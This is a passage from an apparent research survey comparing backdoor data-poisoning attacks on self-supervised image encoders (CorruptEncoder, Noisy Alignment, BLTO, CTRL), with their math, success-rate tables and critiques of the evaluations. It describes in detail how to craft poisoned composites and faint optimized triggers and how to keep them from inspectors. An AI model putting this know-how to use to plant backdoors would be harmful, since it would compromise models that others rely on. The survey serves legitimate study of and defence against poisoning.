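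When $a$ and $\|v_\perp\|$ are both above zero, the derivative with respect to $a$ is negative and the derivative with respect to $\|v_\perp\|$ is positive. Training therefore strengthens the part along the Rottweiler direction and shrinks the remainder. For $a = 0.6$ and $\|v_\perp\| = 0.8$, the derivatives are −0.64 and 0.48, so the two effects are similar in size. At $a = 0$, the derivative with respect to $\|v_\perp\|$ is zero, so training does not suppress the teapot until the trigger has moved the features at least slightly towards the Rottweiler.

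Unlike the patch attack, Noisy Alignment trains the encoder on hundreds of images in which the trigger covers part of an object from outside the target category, as it will in the classifier's test inputs. CorruptEncoder is similar in that it places the trigger on varied backgrounds, but these show scenery rather than objects from other categories.

The best layout is the one from the worked example, in which both pictures are squares of the same size, they touch, and the trigger sits in the center of the shadow image. Chen, Gui and colleagues also require that the two crops not overlap, but this is redundant if each crop lies within its own picture. The proof treats this requirement separately with an approximation, so simple geometry gives a stronger reason to leave no gap, since a gap only adds places where a crop is useless.

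The table gives success rates on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images. "Forced pairs" refers to the earlier experiment in which the attacker controls the training batches.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
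| Forced pairs | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Noisy Alignment matched the forced pairs for SimSiam but fell far short for BYOL and SimCLR. With BYOL, its more elaborate composites gained only 1.2 points over the patch attack. Noisy Alignment can also plant several backdoors at once. With SimSiam and four target categories, each with its own trigger, the success rate was 92.7% for one set of categories and 94.3% for another.

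In these experiments, the Noisy Alignment attacker had about 650 reference images, as many as there were poisoned images, whereas CorruptEncoder+ used the small set that its inventors had published. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success rate kept rising until the attacker had about 1,000 reference images, although 200 shadow images were enough. Noisy Alignment therefore lacks CorruptEncoder's main practical advantage of needing only a few images.

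CorruptEncoder+ also did much worse here than CorruptEncoder did in the original paper. Longer training may be one cause, since Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 200 and reported the final result rather than the best one. When they tracked CorruptEncoder with MoCo v2 and BYOL, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often declined. They suspect that uniformity gradually weakens the link between the trigger and the reference object.

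### Why these attacks work when the one-view control failed

The strength of composite attacks seems to contradict the control experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which the patch attack lost most of its effect when the trigger square could appear in only one of the two views. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment were designed to produce pairs of views with the trigger in only one, yet they are stronger than the patch attack.

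In the control, the encoder could ignore the trigger and still match the dog in both views. If it ignores the trigger in a composite, it must match a teapot in one view to a Rottweiler in the other.

The linear model from the derivation of entanglement makes this easier to see. As before, let $x$ be the Rottweiler, $x^+$ a second view of it, $\tilde{x}$ the teapot, $r$ the trigger, and $\alpha$ the trigger's share of the features. The similarity of the two views is

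$$\text{control:} \quad (1-\alpha)\,f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha\,f(r)\cdot f(x^+)$$

$$\text{composite:} \quad (1-\alpha)\,f(\tilde{x})\cdot f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)\cdot f(x)$$

A trained encoder makes $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$ nearly 1, so in the control it can match the views almost perfectly by setting $\alpha$ to zero, which means ignoring the trigger. In the composite, $f(\tilde{x})\cdot f(x)$ is close to zero because training keeps ordinary teapots and Rottweilers apart, so setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves almost no similarity. The encoder can match these views well only if the trigger has a large share of the features and resembles the Rottweiler.

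The encoder could instead memorize that a particular teapot appears with a particular Rottweiler. Varying the shadow images and backgrounds makes this memorization less useful, because only the trigger recurs across composites.

Chen, Gui and colleagues describe the harmful case as an information leak, in which both crops of a composite contain parts of the reference image and of the trigger, so the encoder can match the crops on their shared content. Composites produce many such pairs, but also some with the reference image in one crop and the trigger in the other. If this explanation is right, composites should fail without these separated pairs, and CorruptEncoder's success rate did fall to about 1% when Zhang and colleagues took both crops from neighboring regions.

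The success of the forced pairs also shows that an encoder can learn to detect a trigger that never appears in both views, as long as matching the views depends on detecting the trigger.

### What a human inspector would see

A composite is much more conspicuous than a photograph with CTRL's faint pattern, and anyone who looked closely at one would probably find it odd. CorruptEncoder's images show a sharp-edged cutout of an animal filling about half of an unrelated scene, next to a square of colored noise. Noisy Alignment's images look like two photographs glued together, with a similar square on one of them.

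An inspector could not treat every composite image as an attack, because odd images are common on the web. Liu and colleagues show ordinary examples from an image search in which two pictures stand side by side. Repetition is a better clue. If CorruptEncoder draws on three reference objects for 650 images, each object appears about 217 times, in the same pose and with the same outline. An inspector who saw only a small random sample could easily miss this, because only one image in 200 is poisoned.

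The attacker can also replace the colored square with a large, faint pattern blended into the part of the canvas beside the object. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 71.7%. In a similar test of Noisy Alignment, a blended trigger raised the success rate from 82.3% to 88.2%. Both changes hide the trigger but leave the composite visible.

Automatic processing could be a bigger obstacle to the attack than human inspection. If a collector trims every image to a central square, the 200 by 100 canvas loses half of the dog and half of the trigger. Crops of the remaining square would rarely show only the dog or only the trigger.

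### Whether clean images of the target category interfere

Dai and colleagues argue that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder work only if the target category is missing from the pretraining data. They think the thousands of clean trucks in CIFAR-10 kept the encoder from forming a stable link between the trigger and the category, so both attacks stayed at chance level when "truck" was the target.

The original experiments contradict the strong form of this claim. CorruptEncoder reached 96.2% with the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog as the target. That breed was one of the categories in the encoder's training set, so the set held more than a thousand clean photographs of it. PoisonedEncoder's backdoor reached 96.5% with "airplane" as the target, and CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 clean airplane images.

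Clean images of the category could either help or hurt the attacker. They help the encoder learn what the category looks like, which makes the classifier more likely to recognize the reference objects. But they also give the encoder many examples of the category without the trigger, which reduces the poisoned images' influence on how it represents the category. A rare category would avoid this competition, as may have happened when Tejankar and colleagues poisoned pictures of a single dish. However, if the encoder trains on only a few reference images and no clean ones, it might represent the category too poorly for the classifier to associate the reference images with that category.

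Noisy Alignment's success rate fell from 84.8% to 77.1% for MoCo v2 and from 97.1% to 84.3% for SimSiam when Chen, Gui and colleagues took the target from a set of ImageNet categories outside the pretraining collection. Clean accuracy also fell, so the drop may be due to poorer features for the new categories. Even when a category is missing, the collection often includes similar ones. For example, CorruptEncoder's main target among the 100 other ImageNet categories was the African hunting dog, and the encoder had already trained on at least one breed of dog. None of these experiments tested the effect of a missing category directly, by removing only the target category from the pretraining collection.

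## Near-invisible triggers optimized against a simulated training run

Composite images are easy to notice, and Gaussian blur defeats CTRL's faint color pattern. BLTO (Bi-Level Trigger Optimization; Sun et al., ICLR 2024) is meant to produce a trigger that is both faint and reliable. The attacker trains a small network to generate the trigger, using a simulation of the victim's training.

### Why invisible triggers from supervised learning do poorly

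*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025) took three invisible triggers designed for supervised classifiers and tested them on self-supervised encoders. WaNet bends the image very slightly, ISSBA hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and the third trigger is a photo filter like those on Instagram. All three did poorly even though the attacker controlled the training, so an attacker who can only add images would probably do no better with them.

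A theorem makes part of the paper's explanation precise, namely that encoders learn to ignore changes like those that augmentation makes. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of augmentations, and call an encoder $f$ perfectly trained if

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(A_1(x)), f(A_2(x))\big) = 1 \quad \text{for all images } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \in \mathcal{A}$$

According to the theorem, such an encoder cannot have a backdoor whose trigger $T$ is one of the augmentations in $\mathcal{A}$. The proof is that if $T$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, then $f(T(x)) = f(A(x))$ for every other augmentation $A$, so a teapot with the trigger has the same features as any ordinary view of that teapot. For example, if the trigger were conversion to grayscale, the classifier would receive the same features for a gray teapot as for a colored one.

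The theorem describes an encoder that has already been perfectly trained. It doesn't rule out an attack that changes the weights so that this is no longer true. It also doesn't apply directly to WaNet, because SimCLR's augmentations don't include the kind of warping WaNet uses. To extend the result to WaNet, the paper argues that real encoders also ignore changes that only resemble their augmentations. As evidence, it reports that a network pretrained with SimCLR had trouble telling WaNet images from ordinary augmented ones.

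The paper's own attack, INACTIVE, provides better evidence. It optimizes a faint trigger to differ in hue, saturation and brightness from augmented images. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Without the loss term that separates the trigger from the augmentations, the rate fell to 67.8%, and for traffic signs it fell from 98.0% to 52.3%. However, the attacker starts from a clean pretrained encoder, knows which augmentations its developers used, and controls the retraining, so INACTIVE is not a poisoning attack. The result supports the design principle, but it doesn't show that images posted on the web could plant the same backdoor.

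Sun and colleagues tested Narcissus, a trigger designed for supervised learning, using only data poisoning. Narcissus optimizes one fixed pattern to resemble the target category, and they let it change each color value by up to 32 levels out of 255. The attack succeeded 73.0% of the time against SimCLR and 58.6% against BYOL, but only 3.5% against SimSiam. An optimized supervised trigger can therefore work on some encoders, but not reliably, even with four times the pixel change that BLTO allows.

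### How BLTO optimizes the trigger

The attacker wants a trigger that moves any image towards the target category in the victim's trained encoder. That encoder depends on the trigger, because the poisoned images are part of its training set. This gives two nested problems:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L\big(\theta';\, D \cup g_\psi(R)\big)$$

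The generator $g_\psi$ is a network with weights $\psi$ that adds the trigger to an image. $D$ is a set of clean images, $R$ is the set of reference images, $x$ is any clean image, and $x_r$ is a reference image. $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the random augmentations, and $L$ is the loss of a self-supervised method such as SimSiam.

BLTO alternates between two loops, because solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a new encoder after every small change to the generator. In the inner loop, the generator adds its current trigger to the reference images, say Rottweilers, and a surrogate encoder trains for some steps on these and the clean images. In the outer loop, the surrogate's weights stay fixed while the generator learns triggers that move the surrogate's features for images of everything else, such as teapots and pandas, closer to its features for Rottweilers. From time to time, the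 attacker resets the surrogate to random weights. Sun and colleagues do this to keep the optimization from getting stuck, but it also trains the generator against many encoders at different stages of training.

BLTO limits the generator's proposed change to 8 levels out of 255 for each color value of each pixel. The trained generator produces the poisoned Rottweiler images for the victim's collection and later adds the trigger to test images. The trigger varies with the image, so the attacker has to compute it for each one and edit the file.

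The surrogate's augmentations include Gaussian blur, so a trigger that blur destroys would do little to improve the generator's objective. The outer loop also trains the generator on images from every category, whereas the patch attack and CTRL expose the encoder to the trigger only on images from the target category.

The trigger for the nautilus contains tentacle-like shapes spread across the whole picture. Sun and colleagues argue that this pattern is hard to crop or blur away and makes poisoned images look even more like the target category. They also think that uniformity pushes the poisoned images apart less because the pattern varies from image to image.

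The trigger is fainter on some datasets than on others. Dai and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.95 between CIFAR-10 images poisoned by BLTO and their originals, about the same as for CTRL. On ImageNet-100, the value was 0.83 for BLTO and 0.99 for CTRL. BLTO can change any one pixel by at most 8 levels, but it can alter the texture of the whole image within that limit.

### Success rates and the role of the simulation

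In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues used SimSiam as the surrogate and poisoned 1% of the images. The targets were trucks in CIFAR-10, apples in CIFAR-100 and the nautilus in ImageNet-100. They tested the encoders with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns each image the most common category among the training images with the closest features. The table shows BLTO's success rates, with CTRL's from the same experiments in parentheses.

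| Collection | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% (32.2%) | 94.8% (23.9%) | 84.6% (34.8%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% (53.5%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 86.2% (65.0%) |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% (46.6%) | 99.8% (43.2%) | 98.6% (35.6%) |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than about one percentage point. But the experiments favored the attacker. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the attacker poisoned the whole target category, so the encoder saw practically no clean images of apples in the first or nautiluses in the second. The attacker also ran the simulation on the same dataset the victim later trained on, although Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the victim's data.

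To find out whether the simulation matters, they removed each loop in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 91.3% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| Outer loop only | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Inner loop only | 12.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Without the outer loop, nothing trains the generator, and success stays close to the chance level of 10%. Without the inner loop, the trigger still works fairly well against SimCLR but almost not at all against SimSiam. Simulated training therefore makes the trigger much more dependable. (BYOL's 97.2% differs from the 94.8% in the main results, apparently for the same setup, so differences of two or three points mean little.)

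### When the victim trains differently

BLTO works across different encoder networks much better than CTRL. Sun and colleagues optimized the trigger with a ResNet-18 and tested it on CIFAR-10 against SimCLR encoders with eight different networks. Success rates ranged from 86.8% to 93.4%. The rate on ShuffleNet-V2 was 87.5%, compared with 38.3% for CTRL in the original CTRL experiments. On ImageNet-100, a trigger optimized with a ResNet-34 also worked on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, though the success rate dropped from 96.5% to 82.7%.

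The choice of surrogate matters more. Triggers optimized with BYOL reached only 72% to 76% on CIFAR-10. Even against victims who used BYOL, triggers optimized with SimSiam worked better, reaching 94.8% compared with 76.4%. Simulating the victim's exact method is evidently not the best strategy, and nobody has explained why SimSiam works so well as a surrogate.

Sun and colleagues also mixed the poisoned CIFAR-10 data with CIFAR-100, keeping poisoned images at 1% of the total:

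| Share of CIFAR-10 in the victim's collection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% |
| 25% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 91.3% |

The attack did best when the victim's data differed most from the attacker's. At a share of 1%, the poisoned trucks must make up nearly all of the CIFAR-10 images, leaving few or no clean CIFAR-10 trucks to offset their effect. The 1% row is also the most realistic, since someone who posts images on the web adds to a collection instead of altering it.

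*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* criticizes BLTO for needing a classifier trained on the same kind of data as the encoder. A test by Sun and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least when the two datasets are similar. When the victim trained the classifier on STL-10, a different set of everyday photographs that also includes trucks, the attack's success rate was between 87.6% and 96.2%.

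Blur did not weaken BLTO in their ImageNet-100 test, but BLTO was less successful when Chen, Gui and colleagues later trained with blur and half as many poisoned images. Its success rate on ImageNet-100 then ranged from 31.6% with SimSiam to 77.6% with BYOL.

Changing the victim's batch size or learning rate shifted success on CIFAR-10 by only a couple of points. The temperature of SimCLR's loss had a drastic effect:

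| Temperature $\tau$ | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.9% | 90.1% |

The pattern fits the idea that uniformity weakens backdoors. A low temperature pushes an image hardest away from its nearest negatives, which for a poisoned image include other poisoned images. If the numbers are right, a victim could block BLTO without losing accuracy by choosing a low temperature. But Sun and colleagues also report that BLTO succeeded about 91% of the time in another SimCLR experiment on CIFAR-10, for which they give a temperature of 0.2. The two results can't both hold for the same setup, so the temperature test needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

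### How much of the effect comes from poisoning

A high success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger does little to an unpoisoned encoder. Chen, Gui and colleagues report that BLTO's trigger has success rates of 80% to 90% against unpoisoned encoders on CIFAR-10. On this account, the trigger is mostly an adversarial perturbation, so the attacker could skip the poisoning, and a victim who removed every poisoned image would still be exposed.

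BLTO's algorithm could easily produce a trigger that also works on a clean encoder. Each outer step adjusts the trigger against a fixed surrogate, as in a search for an adversarial perturbation. The surrogate has trained on data that is 99% clean, and the periodic resets favor triggers that work on many encoders instead of one.

Chen, Gui and colleagues say they correct BLTO's results by normalizing with the success rate on a clean encoder, and their numbers are consistent with simply subtracting that rate. For MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, they correct the measured 99.1% to 13.1%, which implies a rate of 86.0% on the clean encoder, within the range they give. The last column below is calculated the same way from their other results.

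| Collection | Method | Measured | Corrected | Implied rate, clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 9.1% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 17.7% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 15.6% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 47.1% | 30.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 23.1% | 8.5% |
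| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 33.8% | 17.2% |

Subtracting the clean encoder's error rate can make the poisoning look weaker than it is. If the clean encoder already gets 86% of images with the trigger wrong, poisoning can add at most 14 points, and it added 13.1. Assuming that the poisoned encoder also gets those 86% wrong, poisoning made the trigger work on 94% of the remaining images. For the other three methods on CIFAR-10, the share is between 92% and 95%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore fit either a weak backdoor or a very strong one, because too few images remain to tell them apart.

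The objection is weaker on ImageNet-100. The clean encoder's implied rates are well above the 1% chance level, but subtracting them leaves 61% to 75% of the measured success, so poisoning seems to cause most of the effect.

Sun and colleagues report chance-level baseline rates for unpoisoned encoders. If they measured these rates with BLTO's trigger, the results contradict those of Chen, Gui and colleagues. But they use one set of baseline figures for all three attacks in the comparison and don't indicate which trigger, if any, was on the images. An accurate classifier would give about the same rates with no trigger.

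Their supplementary results for MoCo list a success rate of 90.9% for an unpoisoned encoder, which would support the objection. The number is probably a copying error, because it and two adjacent numbers also appear in the batch-size results for SimCLR.

The temperature test is evidence against the idea that BLTO's trigger fools almost any CIFAR-10 encoder. If it did, it should also have fooled the SimCLR encoder trained at a temperature of 0.1, but success there was at chance level. Encoders trained at low temperatures may resist the trigger, or those figures may be wrong.

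The re-evaluation by Dai and colleagues, in which BLTO again exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10, offers some indirect evidence. They measured how much a trigger increases the average cosine similarity between the features of different images. BLTO's ImageNet-100 trigger raised it by 0.11 to 0.24 in poisoned encoders, and by 0.03 to 0.12 in encoders trained on clean CIFAR-10. CTRL's triggers changed it by at most about 0.01 in encoders trained on clean data. BLTO's trigger thus has a noticeable effect even without poisoning. However, the measurement doesn't show whether the features move towards the target category, and a plain patch also made the features of clean encoders somewhat more alike.

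Researchers could settle the dispute with little compute by testing a poisoned and an unpoisoned encoder on the same images with the same BLTO trigger and publishing both attack success rates. A trigger with a lower rate on the unpoisoned encoder would make the backdoor's effect easier to measure.

### Optimized triggers since BLTO

Of the six poisoning attacks that Dai and colleagues compared in 2026, only BLTO optimizes its trigger. Other recent work on optimized triggers assumes a more powerful attacker. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also uses two loops and a generator that makes a different trigger for each image, but its outer loop trains the encoder that the attacker will distribute. The attack therefore works only on people who download an encoder from an untrusted source.

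Both DSBA and INACTIVE present BLTO as less effective than their own attacks, citing its 84.6% success rate against SimSiam on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the nine results in BLTO's main comparison. The attackers also aren't comparable, because those in DSBA and INACTIVE write the encoder's loss function, while BLTO's can't modify the encoder directly. Their higher success rates are therefore little evidence of which trigger would work better in poisoned data.

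*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attacks face encoders with triggers that could pass for natural variation, such as a different eyebrow shape or makeup. Some defenses add noise to an image and flag it if its features hardly change, so FIDA trains the encoder to make the features of triggered images unusually sensitive to noise. This again requires control of the training, because the attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder with full access to its weights.

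*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes an attack that works by poisoning alone. Contrastive clustering sorts unlabeled images into groups and needs no later classifier. Besides the usual loss on pairs of views, it has a second loss that makes the two views of an image fall into the same group. A trigger that survives augmentation can therefore affect both the features and the grouping.

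The triggers in this attack are small, visible grids of random colors, much like the original patches, and they are not optimized. "Hidden" in the title means only that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In the main experiments, each category gets its own patch during training, and the attacker later puts the wrong category's patch on an image to disrupt the grouping. The poisoning rates are high, from 5% to 20%, or 650 to 2,600 of the 13,000 images in ImageNet-10.

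The clustering study does include the control at issue in the dispute over BLTO, a test of the trigger on an unpoisoned model. Adding the patches lowered that model's clustering accuracy on ImageNet-10 only from 89.5% to 89.0%, so the patches themselves can cause almost none of the damage to a poisoned model on that dataset.

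## Why published success rates disagree

The patch attack is the usual baseline in later papers, so several groups have run it on ImageNet-100. Their success rates range from about 1%, which is chance, to 70%.

| Study | Poisoning rate | MoCo v2 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues (original attack) | 0.5% | 9.3% | – | 29.1% | – |
| Li and colleagues (CTRL) | 1% | – | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
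| Sun and colleagues (BLTO) | 1% | – | 6.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues (CorruptEncoder) | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues (Noisy Alignment) | 0.5% | 50.9% | 33.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% |
| Dai and colleagues (re-evaluation) | 1% | near chance | near chance | near chance | near chance |

The training method explains only part of this, because the rates for MoCo v2 alone run from chance to 50.9%.

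### What differs between the experiments

The papers' setups differ in several ways. This table excludes the BLTO experiments, which used a ResNet-34 and had a clean accuracy of 71% to 77%. The other five groups used a ResNet-18.

| Study | Image width in pixels | Patch width in pixels | Patch's share of the image | Passes over the data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 224 | 50 | 5.0% | 200 | 50–62% |
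| Li and colleagues | 64 | about 5 | about 0.6% | 500 | 39–43% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 224 | 40 | 3.2% | 200 | 70% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | 224 | 50 | 5.0% | 300 | 67–80% |
| Dai and colleagues | 224 | same as on CIFAR-10 | very small | 600 | 33–53% |

Differences in poisoning rate make the disagreement harder to explain. Poisoning more images greatly strengthened the original attack, but the three groups that poisoned 1% of the images got some of the lowest success rates.

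Patch size is a better candidate. Dai and colleagues kept the patch the same size in pixels when they moved from 32-pixel to 224-pixel images, and they blame this for the failure on ImageNet-100. Their image comparisons fit that explanation. A patch covering 5% of a photograph should lower its structural similarity to the original, probably to around 0.95, but their poisoned photographs score 0.991. The direct tests of trigger size used composite attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that one of these, CorruptEncoder, works well once the trigger is more than about 20 pixels wide, or 0.8% of the area of a 224-pixel image. The patches in the CTRL paper and the re-evaluation both seem to be smaller than that, though the plain patch attack may have a different threshold.

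The choice of category could explain the 5.5% in the CorruptEncoder paper, but patch size can't, because CorruptEncoder itself reached 96.2% with the same 40-pixel patch. Zhang and colleagues attacked one category, the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, and four of the ten categories in the original MoCo v2 experiments had success rates below 5.5%. When Zhang and colleagues tried four other targets with a different classifier, the patch attack's success rate varied from 8.0% for the Rottweiler to 18.3% for the komondor. But an easy category is unlikely to account for the 50.9% that Chen, Gui and colleagues measured with MoCo v2, since the easiest of the original ten, the tabby cat, reached only 30%.

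Success rates also depend on how many labels the final classifier is trained on. In the original experiments with MoCo v2, using 10% of the labels instead of 1% raised the average rate from 9.3% to 12.2%, but it raised the Rottweiler's rate from 9.3% to 26.5%.

Chen, Gui and colleagues also scale every feature vector to length one before training the probe. These papers include no test of how this affects the attack, but the effect is probably only indirect. Multiplying $h$ by a positive number multiplies every score $w_c \cdot h$ by the same number, so the ranking of the categories can change only through the constants $b_c$. But scaling also changes how much each labeled image influences the fit, so it could change the weights.

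Training length has no consistent effect across the papers. CorruptEncoder's success rate often declined late in training, but Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for longer than the original paper did and got much higher rates. Longer training therefore may not be why the patch attack did worse in the re-evaluation, which used 600 passes. Chen, Gui and colleagues also reported final results, so choosing a favorable checkpoint can't explain their high rates. It could still inflate results elsewhere, because Dai and colleagues saw success rates fluctuate considerably during training on ImageNet-100.

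Gaussian blur, which defeats CTRL on most encoders, should matter little for the original patch, whose colored cells are each about 12 pixels wide.

Some of the differences come from scoring. Li and colleagues put the trigger on the whole test set, including images of the target category, so target images that the classifier recognizes correctly count as successes. On CIFAR-10, an attack that works on 30% of images from other categories would score 36% if the classifier recognizes 90% of the target category's images. On ImageNet-100, including the target category changes the score by at most one percentage point. Li and colleagues also describe training the classifier on 50 images per category from the test set, then measuring accuracy on the full test set. ImageNet-100 has exactly 50 test images per category, so if the description is accurate, the classifier was trained on all the clean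 images used to test it.

A comparison of the CTRL and BLTO papers suggests that no single setting explains the disagreement. Both papers test the patch attack at a 1% poisoning rate with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. The CTRL paper reports higher success rates on CIFAR-10 (33% to 53%, against 13% to 21%), but the BLTO paper reports higher rates on CIFAR-100 (10% to 42%, against 4% to 6%). A smaller patch or longer training would normally shift the results on both datasets in the same direction. The choice of target categories may be responsible, but that is a guess.

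The gap between 9.3% and 50.9% for MoCo v2 is the hardest to explain. Chen, Gui and colleagues took their triggers, their ImageNet-100 split and most of their training settings from the original paper. The documented changes are 300 passes instead of 200, batches of 512 instead of 256, the scaled features and, apparently, 10% of the labels instead of 1%. Of these, only the number of labels has a measured effect on the patch attack, and on average that effect is far too small to explain the gap.

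### Six attacks under one protocol

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues published a comparison that removes many of these differences. They ran six poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 against SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, always with a ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 1%, 600 passes over the data and trucks as the target category. They then ran four of the attacks on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Success rate on ImageNet-100 |
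|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | near chance |
| CTRL | 97.9% (SimCLR), 93.2% (SimSiam), about 66% (BYOL), chance (MoCo v2) | near chance |
| BLTO | 91% to 93% | about 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | above 88%, nearly 100% for SimCLR and BYOL | about 85% (MoCo v2), nearly 100% for the others |
| PoisonedEncoder | about 10%, which is chance | – |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10%, which is chance | – |

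BLTO and Noisy Alignment hold up best. Noisy Alignment even did better here than in its own paper, where it reached 73% to 86% on CIFAR-10 with about five times as many poisoned images. As noted earlier, BLTO's trigger may also fool unpoisoned encoders, so poisoning may not account for all of its success.

CTRL's results depend heavily on the training method. Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's slowly changing second encoder makes it less sensitive to the frequency pattern. But BYOL has such an encoder too, and CTRL succeeded against it about two thirds of the time. Blur, which weakened CTRL in earlier tests, is another possible cause. If the re-evaluation used each method's usual augmentations, MoCo v2 may have been trained with blur and SimCLR without it, so the methods would differ in blur as well as in the loss.

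The ImageNet-100 encoders are also weak. An unpoisoned MoCo v2 encoder reached a clean accuracy of only 32% after 600 passes. In the original patch experiments, the figure was 50% after 200 passes, with a probe trained on 1% of the labels. A backdoor can still work in a weak encoder, since Noisy Alignment reached a success rate of about 85% with MoCo v2. But the weak encoders may have made the patch and CTRL attacks less effective, and the patch was already far smaller than the one in the original attack. The near-chance result is therefore little evidence of how well a patch that covers 5% of the image would work.

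### The composite attacks in the re-evaluation

Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to the clean truck images in the pretraining data, and they dropped both attacks before moving to ImageNet-100. However, both attacks have succeeded elsewhere with a target category that was present in the pretraining data (see the section on composite images).

Noisy Alignment is another counterexample from the re-evaluation. It is also a composite attack, and it succeeded with the same clean trucks in the same collection. Clean trucks alone therefore can't stop every composite attack, but they might stop one that uses only a few reference images, as CorruptEncoder does.

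PoisonedEncoder may have failed simply because its main version targets particular images and has no trigger, so it should score at chance on arbitrary images with a trigger added. Li and colleagues also measured chance-level rates for it on all three of their datasets and gave this explanation. The attack worked much better when Zhang and colleagues gave it a patch trigger. The three results are compatible if the groups tested different versions.

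The CorruptEncoder paper tested the attack on photographs of ordinary size, while the re-evaluation tested it only on images 32 pixels wide. A fair test would also have included ImageNet-100. Even the lower rates that Chen, Gui and colleagues measured on that dataset, 20% to 55%, are far above chance.

### Learning a trigger and tying it to a category

A backdoor works only if the encoder learns the trigger and associates it with the target category, so a researcher can't tell from a low success rate which step failed.

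Dai and colleagues measured something closer to the first. They took $n$ clean images from categories other than the target and computed the average cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs $x_i$:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

They then added the trigger to the same images and recomputed the average, $S'$. The difference $\Delta = S' - S$ measures how much the trigger makes unrelated images resemble one another.

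A simple model shows how images can cluster without the attack succeeding. Suppose that the features of different clean images, $u_i$, are perpendicular vectors of length one, and that the trigger adds a shared direction $r$ perpendicular to all of them:

$$v_i = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,u_i + \beta r$$

Any two images with the trigger then have a similarity of $\beta^2$, which is 0.16 for $\beta = 0.4$. If $r$ is also perpendicular to the probe's weight vectors, the trigger only multiplies every $w_c \cdot u_i$ by 0.92, so the ranking of the classes stays the same apart from a small effect of the constants. A teapot with the trigger is still classified as a teapot because the encoder has learned the trigger without associating it with Rottweilers.

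The measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same separation:

| Attack | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 0.131 |
| CTRL | 0.315 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.202 |
| BLTO | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.558 | 0.378 |

With SimCLR, the patch drew images together slightly more than BLTO's trigger did. But BLTO succeeded 91% of the time and the patch at most 39%. The patch's main problem on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to be its weak link to the target category.

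Dai and colleagues' tables show that triggers can make images cluster even when the attack is weak, but that the clustering almost disappears when the attack fails completely. This is narrower than their conclusion that triggers consistently cause clustering, even in weak attacks. The patch with MoCo v2 succeeded only about 13% of the time but still had a $\Delta$ of 0.054, compared with at most 0.024 for MoCo v2 encoders trained on other, clean datasets. CTRL failed completely with MoCo v2, and its $\Delta$ was 0.007, lower than the 0.011 for an encoder trained on clean STL-10 images. On ImageNet-100, where the attacks also failed, $\Delta$ was at most 0.006 for the patch and 0.0002 for CTRL. In these cases the encoder apparently never learned the trigger, as one would expect if the patch was too small or if augmentation removed the pattern.

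### Using the trigger as a watermark

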